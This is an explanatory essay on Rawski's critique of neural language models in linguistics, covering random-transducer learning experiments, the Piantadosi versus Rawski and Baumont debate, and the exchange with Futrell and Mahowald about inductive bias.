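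Because a single hand-made dataset can mislead in either direction, Rawski and his colleagues generated 2,800 transducers at random for *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages* (Valvoda, Saphra et al., 2022). Each had an input alphabet of 10 symbols, an output alphabet of 30, and usually between 10 and 100 states. For each transition, the step a transducer takes when it reads a symbol, the team chose the next state and the output symbol at random. They then used random walks through each transducer to produce 20,000 input–output pairs, or 40,000 for some of the mid-sized transducers. They trained a recurrent network with attention on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

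The networks tended either to learn a transducer completely or to fail almost completely, depending on how often the training examples used each transition. They generalised once every transition had appeared in about 400 examples, and mostly failed below that. Larger transducers were harder to learn because the same number of examples had to cover more transitions. A transducer with 10 states has at most 100 transitions, while one with 100 states can have 1,000.

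The figure of 400 depends on the size of the network. When Valvoda and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from 200 to 300 units, the network succeeded with fewer examples per transition. Scoring may also partly explain why the divide is so sharp. If an answer counts only when the whole string is right, a network that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time scores 82%, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time scores about 1%. Steady improvement on single steps would then look like a sudden jump.

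The team also tried OSTIA, an algorithm that provably finds the right transducer if its data include certain key examples. This is the kind of guarantee Rawski wants from a theory of learning. But OSTIA's running time grows with the cube of the amount of data, and the algorithm had not finished after three days on a full set of 20,000 pairs. The researchers cut its data to 1,000 pairs, so its results could not be compared fairly with those of the networks.

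SCAN did not fit the pattern. Written as a transducer, it needs 7,728 states, far more than any of the random ones, so 20,000 examples should have been much too few, but the network learned it almost perfectly. Valvoda and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a very small grammar of another type, one that builds phrases out of phrases, can generate all of SCAN. "Twice" does the same thing to every action, so an example with "walk twice" can also help with "jump twice". A transducer needs separate states for each action to track which one it has just read. In a randomly wired transducer, one transition gives no information about the next, so a learner has to pick them up one by one.

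The objection to the no-free-lunch theorem applies here too. Real languages are not a random sample of transducers, just as they are not a random sample of labellings, so failure on random transducers is weak evidence about language. Results on SCAN suggest that these networks have a bias towards reusable phrases, which transition counts don't capture. After publication, the team added a note saying they had not meant to claim that finite-state transducers can model how natural-language sentences get their meanings.

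Both experiments used small recurrent networks that started with no knowledge and were trained on at most tens of thousands of examples. Current language models are transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence and train on far more text, so neither the accuracy figures nor the threshold of 400 applies to them. *CompoST* (2025), a later benchmark, uses more natural material to test whether these models interpret questions compositionally. However, nobody has a complete list of transitions to count for ordinary English.

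## What does Rawski argue about language models, and how have others answered?

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the success of language models undermines nearly every strong claim by generative linguists that language is innate. Rawski and Lucie Baumont answered that month with a single page titled *Modern language models refute nothing*.

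### Piantadosi's claim

Generative linguists had long held that a learner needs certain grammatical principles from the start. One of these explains why English speakers reject "What did Ana meet the man who bought?", although they can easily work out what it would mean. Language models learned to produce grammatical text by predicting the next word, without such principles built in. Piantadosi concluded from this that the principles were unnecessary.

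Piantadosi also argued that a trained model is itself a theory of language, and offered an analogy from physics. A physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance, r, or with the square of distance can write one equation that covers both:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²).

At a distance of 2, the force is 0.5 if α is 1 and 0.25 if α is 0. A measurement of 0.25 therefore favours α = 0, the inverse-square law, and the physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting one number. On Piantadosi's account, training a language model selects a theory in the same way, by fitting billions of numbers. Unlike with α, nobody can simply read off which theory those numbers represent.

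### The one-page reply

Rawski and Baumont objected to inferring how a model works from what it does. In a postscript to the revised version of his paper, Piantadosi (2024) summarises their charge as "affirming the consequent", a logical fallacy. Anyone who goes swimming gets wet, but a wet person may have been in the shower. Likewise, a model that worked as people do would write as they do, but a model that writes as people do may work differently.

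Rawski and Baumont use the solar system as a historical example. The old model with the Earth at the centre predicted the planets' positions well. The model with the Sun at the centre "predicted worse, yet explained far more", according to their reply, which Fulton (2023) quotes in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*. Rawski and Baumont credit the achievements of physics to explanation rather than accurate prediction, and call the supposed theory inside a language model a "tool-driven kludge".

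Baumont is probably the astrophysicist of that name at Université Paris-Saclay who worked with Zhang, Kilbinger and colleagues on *Point-Spread Function errors for weak lensing* (2024), a study of how image blur affects measurements of the way gravity bends light from distant galaxies.

Piantadosi grants that the argument is not deductively valid but replies that very little in science is. If an engineer uses the equations of thermodynamics to build a steam engine and it runs as predicted, the engineer has good reason to trust the equations more. Piantadosi would express this in terms of probability.

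How strongly grammatical text suggests that a model handles grammar as people do depends on how many other ways there are to produce such text. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model handles grammar as people do, and is sure that any such model would write grammatically. If only one in ten models that work differently would also write grammatically, seeing grammatical text should raise their estimate to 53%. If nine in ten would, the estimate should rise only to 11%. Rawski thinks there are many other ways to write grammatical text. Piantadosi points out that networks with equal power in principle differ greatly in how well they predict text, so we can learn something from the success of a particular design.

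Piantadosi also thinks the planetary example leaves out data. Physicists spent $9 billion on the Large Hadron Collider to test their theories, while generative linguists had not entered a grammar in SyntaxGym, a public set of grammatical tests on which a version of the model GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. The later history of astronomy gives some support to each side. Copernicus's followers were right to keep a theory that did not yet make better predictions. But in 1627 Johannes Kepler published Sun-centred tables far more accurate than earlier ones, which probably helped the theory win.

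### What the reply leaves standing

The charge of affirming the consequent doesn't apply to Piantadosi's argument about innate principles. If a linguist claims that nothing could learn a certain pattern without a particular built-in principle, one system that learns it without that principle refutes the claim, even if the system is nothing like a person. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) defends this narrower use of models to test claims about what is possible.

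However, most linguists who make such claims mean that children could not learn the pattern from the speech they hear. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object that children need several orders of magnitude less data than the models, and that prediction alone is not explanation. Piantadosi accepts that the models' datasets are at least a few thousand times larger than a child's, but thinks the models need most of the extra data to learn meaning and knowledge of the world. He cites work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words, which is as many as a child hears while growing up, reliably encoded most features of syntax. If models trained on that little data can also learn the hard cases, the argument from sparse data is a much weaker objection to them.

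Katzir (2023) sides with Rawski on the larger question, arguing that models such as GPT-3 are useful engineering tools but poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

Fulton also denies that language models explain language, but is less sure that tools and theories are separate. In Fulton's example, engineers study everything known about card players and build a machine whose moves match those of professionals. Fulton sees no reason why the machine's principles should explain a card player's mind, but points out that linguists' tree diagrams and tables of constraints are also tools that require a leap from model to reality. Fulton would let researchers use a language model as evidence against a linguistic theory only if they supplied a separate theory connecting the model to the facts of language, preferably by cause and effect.

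Piantadosi doubts that science can always meet a demand like that. There is probably no simple theory of why a share has a particular price, and quantum mechanics is good science although nobody finds it intuitive. The comparison with quantum mechanics is weak, because physicists can write its laws in a few lines and derive predictions from them, which nobody can do for a language model. Piantadosi's point about the explanations generative linguists prefer is better. In "He thinks John is tired", "he" cannot refer to John, and linguists explain this with a rule called Principle C. No one has shown how a brain stores Principle C, so that explanation is also incomplete.

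### Clever Hans, falling leaves and "strawberry"

Rawski made this case to a general audience on the San José State University podcast. The episode is undated but is probably from 2024, when the "strawberry" error Rawski mentions became widely known.

Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators found that it was watching its trainer's body language, and got the answer right only if the trainer knew it. Rawski says that modern AI systems are likewise built on "extremely clever cheating". He means this partly as praise, because he finds it remarkable how much behaviour can be approximated with statistics and a lot of data. But he thinks scientists learn nothing about language from it.

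The investigators caught Hans by changing the test so that his trick no longer worked, and linguists can test a language model in a similar way. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe a test in which a researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A program that only counts sequences of up to four words will fail, because "keys" is too far from the verb. GPT-2 favoured the correct verb in all but a few such comparisons, and people produce the correct verb in these sentences about 85% of the time.

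The comparison has to be this narrow because a sentence's raw probability also depends on how common its words are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence has rarer words. Passing the narrower test doesn't establish that a model has a human grammar, but it does rule out one kind of trick, so a sceptic has to suggest another. Sometimes a sceptic can, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that simple word-counting programs also do fairly well on parts of a popular grammar benchmark.

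Rawski also compares a language model to a physicist who films leaves falling outside the window and analyses the footage statistically. The physicist might learn to predict how a leaf will fall, but would still not know the law of gravity, and Rawski says any physics department would laugh at the claim to have found it. The comparison fairly describes what a language model does with text, but it fits less well what researchers do with the model. The physicist can only watch the film, while researchers can retrain a model without certain sentences, or alter its internal activity and see which outputs change. Futrell and Mahowald conclude from such experiments that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences. Rawski anticipates this argument, saying it isn't clear what we would learn about people even if we found the part of the machine that makes verbs agree with subjects.

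The "strawberry" example is the weakest of the three. When Rawski asked ChatGPT how many times the letter "r" occurs in the word, it kept answering two. He took this as a sign that more data will not give a system the grammar. Current models usually answer correctly. The mistake was never good evidence about grammar, because models generally process text in chunks larger than a letter, as Piantadosi notes, and so have no direct access to a word's spelling. Many people who cannot read know the grammar of their language but could not count the letters either.

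Rawski's main argument doesn't depend on the example. He would still compare a model that never made a mistake to the footage of the leaves, so no improvement in performance could count against his argument. To change his mind, someone would have to find out how the models work and show that people do something similar.

### Hard and soft biases

The most recent round began when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by Futrell and Mahowald with replies from other researchers. Futrell and Mahowald imagine a lunch between Norm, a theoretical linguist, and Claudette, who builds language models. They argue that the models do not replace linguistic theory but can teach linguists a good deal about how language is learned. In their commentary, *You can't be neutral on a moving train* (2026), Heinz and Rawski say that Norm is on the menu and call this centrism an illusion.

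Much of the technical disagreement is about inductive bias. A hard bias excludes a grammar, while a soft one only makes it less likely. A learner with a hard bias against Rawski's even-noun language could not learn it. One with a soft bias might initially rate it 999 times less likely than a language with no such rule. If half of the sentences in an ordinary language have an even number of nouns, each even sentence doubles the odds in favour of the rule. Ten in a row would multiply the odds by 1,024, just enough to make the learner favour the rule.

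Futrell and Mahowald think linguists were wrong to assume that bias must be a limit on the hypothesis space. Heinz and Rawski answer that the soft biases Futrell and Mahowald cite depend on hard ones. These hard biases include a fixed class of computable hypotheses, a measure of simplicity tied to the network's design, and the assumption that training examples are independent draws from one source.

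In their response, Futrell and Mahowald say this makes the term trivial. No learner can consider a hypothesis that cannot be computed, so every learner has a hard bias in that sense. Researchers were surprised to find that the limits on what large networks can represent matter less than the networks' preferences within those limits. The same networks that can memorise randomly labelled pictures also generalise well from correctly labelled ones. Their limits are the same in both cases, so the limits cannot explain why they generalise.

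Futrell and Mahowald make the stronger case in this exchange over terms. But Heinz and Rawski also argue that the compressibility of text does not establish that a network's measure of simplicity fits human grammar. This point doesn't depend on the word "hard", and it continues their no-free-lunch argument of 2019.

### Is a general bias specific after all?

Futrell and Mahowald propose two biases that might help a network learn language, though neither is specific to language. One is information locality, a preference for patterns in which words that help predict each other are close together. The other is low sensitivity, a preference for patterns in which a small change to the input seldom changes the output.

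Heinz and Rawski object that both biases depend on the type of network and the task. They conclude that these, like all "domain-general" biases, are domain-specific biases of a different sort. Futrell and Mahowald reply that cognitive scientists call a learner domain-general if its biases do not restrict it to language. If depending on an architecture were enough to make a bias domain-specific, no learner could be domain-general.

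In the even-noun language, adding or removing a single noun always changes whether a sentence is grammatical, so the pattern is as sensitive as a pattern can be. A learner biased against sensitive patterns would avoid it without knowing anything about nouns or grammar. Such a bias would be a rival explanation for the pattern's absence from human languages, which Rawski hopes to explain by the class of patterns those languages draw on. Heinz and Rawski are right that the bias varies with the machine, since a recurrent network can keep track of odd and even with one stored bit. Linguists would therefore have to test whether people have the bias rather than infer it from a transformer.

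Researchers have some evidence about which languages models and people find hard to learn. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 study they co-wrote, in which each of several "impossible" variants of English was harder for models to learn than English itself. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. If people were unable to learn impossible languages, the participants should have struggled. But they were adults studying a foreign language and may have treated the rules as a puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about the limits on what a child can learn.

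### Have the models taught linguists anything?

Heinz and Rawski's broadest complaint is that language models have revealed almost no new phenomena and explained nothing of theoretical significance. Even the tests researchers use on them come from linguists' earlier discoveries. Heinz and Rawski suspect Futrell and Mahowald of wanting to turn linguistics into a niche within psychology, where, they say, many results fail to replicate and theories come and go without cumulative progress. They do not reject neural networks as such, and criticise Futrell and Mahowald for leaving out thirty years of work in which generative linguists used them.

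Futrell and Mahowald say they are baffled by the suspicion and call the remarks on psychology a sneering dismissal of a productive field. They answer that experiments on language models build on one another. Their main example is research on the filler–gap dependency, such as the link between "what" and the empty place after "buy" in "What did Ana buy?". Since 2018, researchers have tested whether models learn these links, challenged the early results and refined the methods. Futrell and Mahowald add that some of the biases found in networks match properties of language that linguists had overlooked or not emphasised.

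Studies of gaps have built on one another, but not all of their results favour the models. In another commentary, Lidz and Howitt describe an experiment in which extra training on sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed" taught a model where such sentences are impossible, but made it worse at recognising the limits on a different construction, as in "Syntax is easy to ignore". People apply the same limits to both. Other researchers have found that a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for several kinds of gap, though Lidz and Howitt suspect this is because those sentences look alike.

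A series of experiments can also be cumulative without explaining much about people, and Heinz and Rawski ask for that explanation. Futrell and Mahowald concede much of this, as they do not think language models have matched linguistic theory in explaining human language. They expect the models to contribute more as research improves, but Heinz and Rawski see no reason for linguists to wait for that.

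### Did the 2023 note say that networks can approximate anything?

Futrell and Mahowald list Rawski and Baumont first among several authors whom they describe as arguing that neural networks could learn to approximate anything, so their success with language is uninformative. They compare this argument to a complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets. With enough epicycles one can fit any path, so a good fit reveals nothing about how planets move. Heinz and Rawski say that Rawski and Baumont's one-page note makes no such claim.

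The published accounts of the note support them. Piantadosi's summary and Fulton's quotations both present an objection about prediction and explanation, and neither includes the claim, although neither reprints the whole page. The argument about epicycles works only against a device flexible enough to fit anything, whereas Rawski and Baumont's would apply even to a network that could learn only human languages. The mix-up is easy to understand because both arguments use Ptolemy's astronomy.

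The claim would also fit badly with Rawski and Heinz's 2019 argument that every network has biases. Noam Chomsky's view is closer to the one Futrell and Mahowald describe. In a letter that Piantadosi quotes, Chomsky compares language models to a physical theory consisting of the words "Anything goes."
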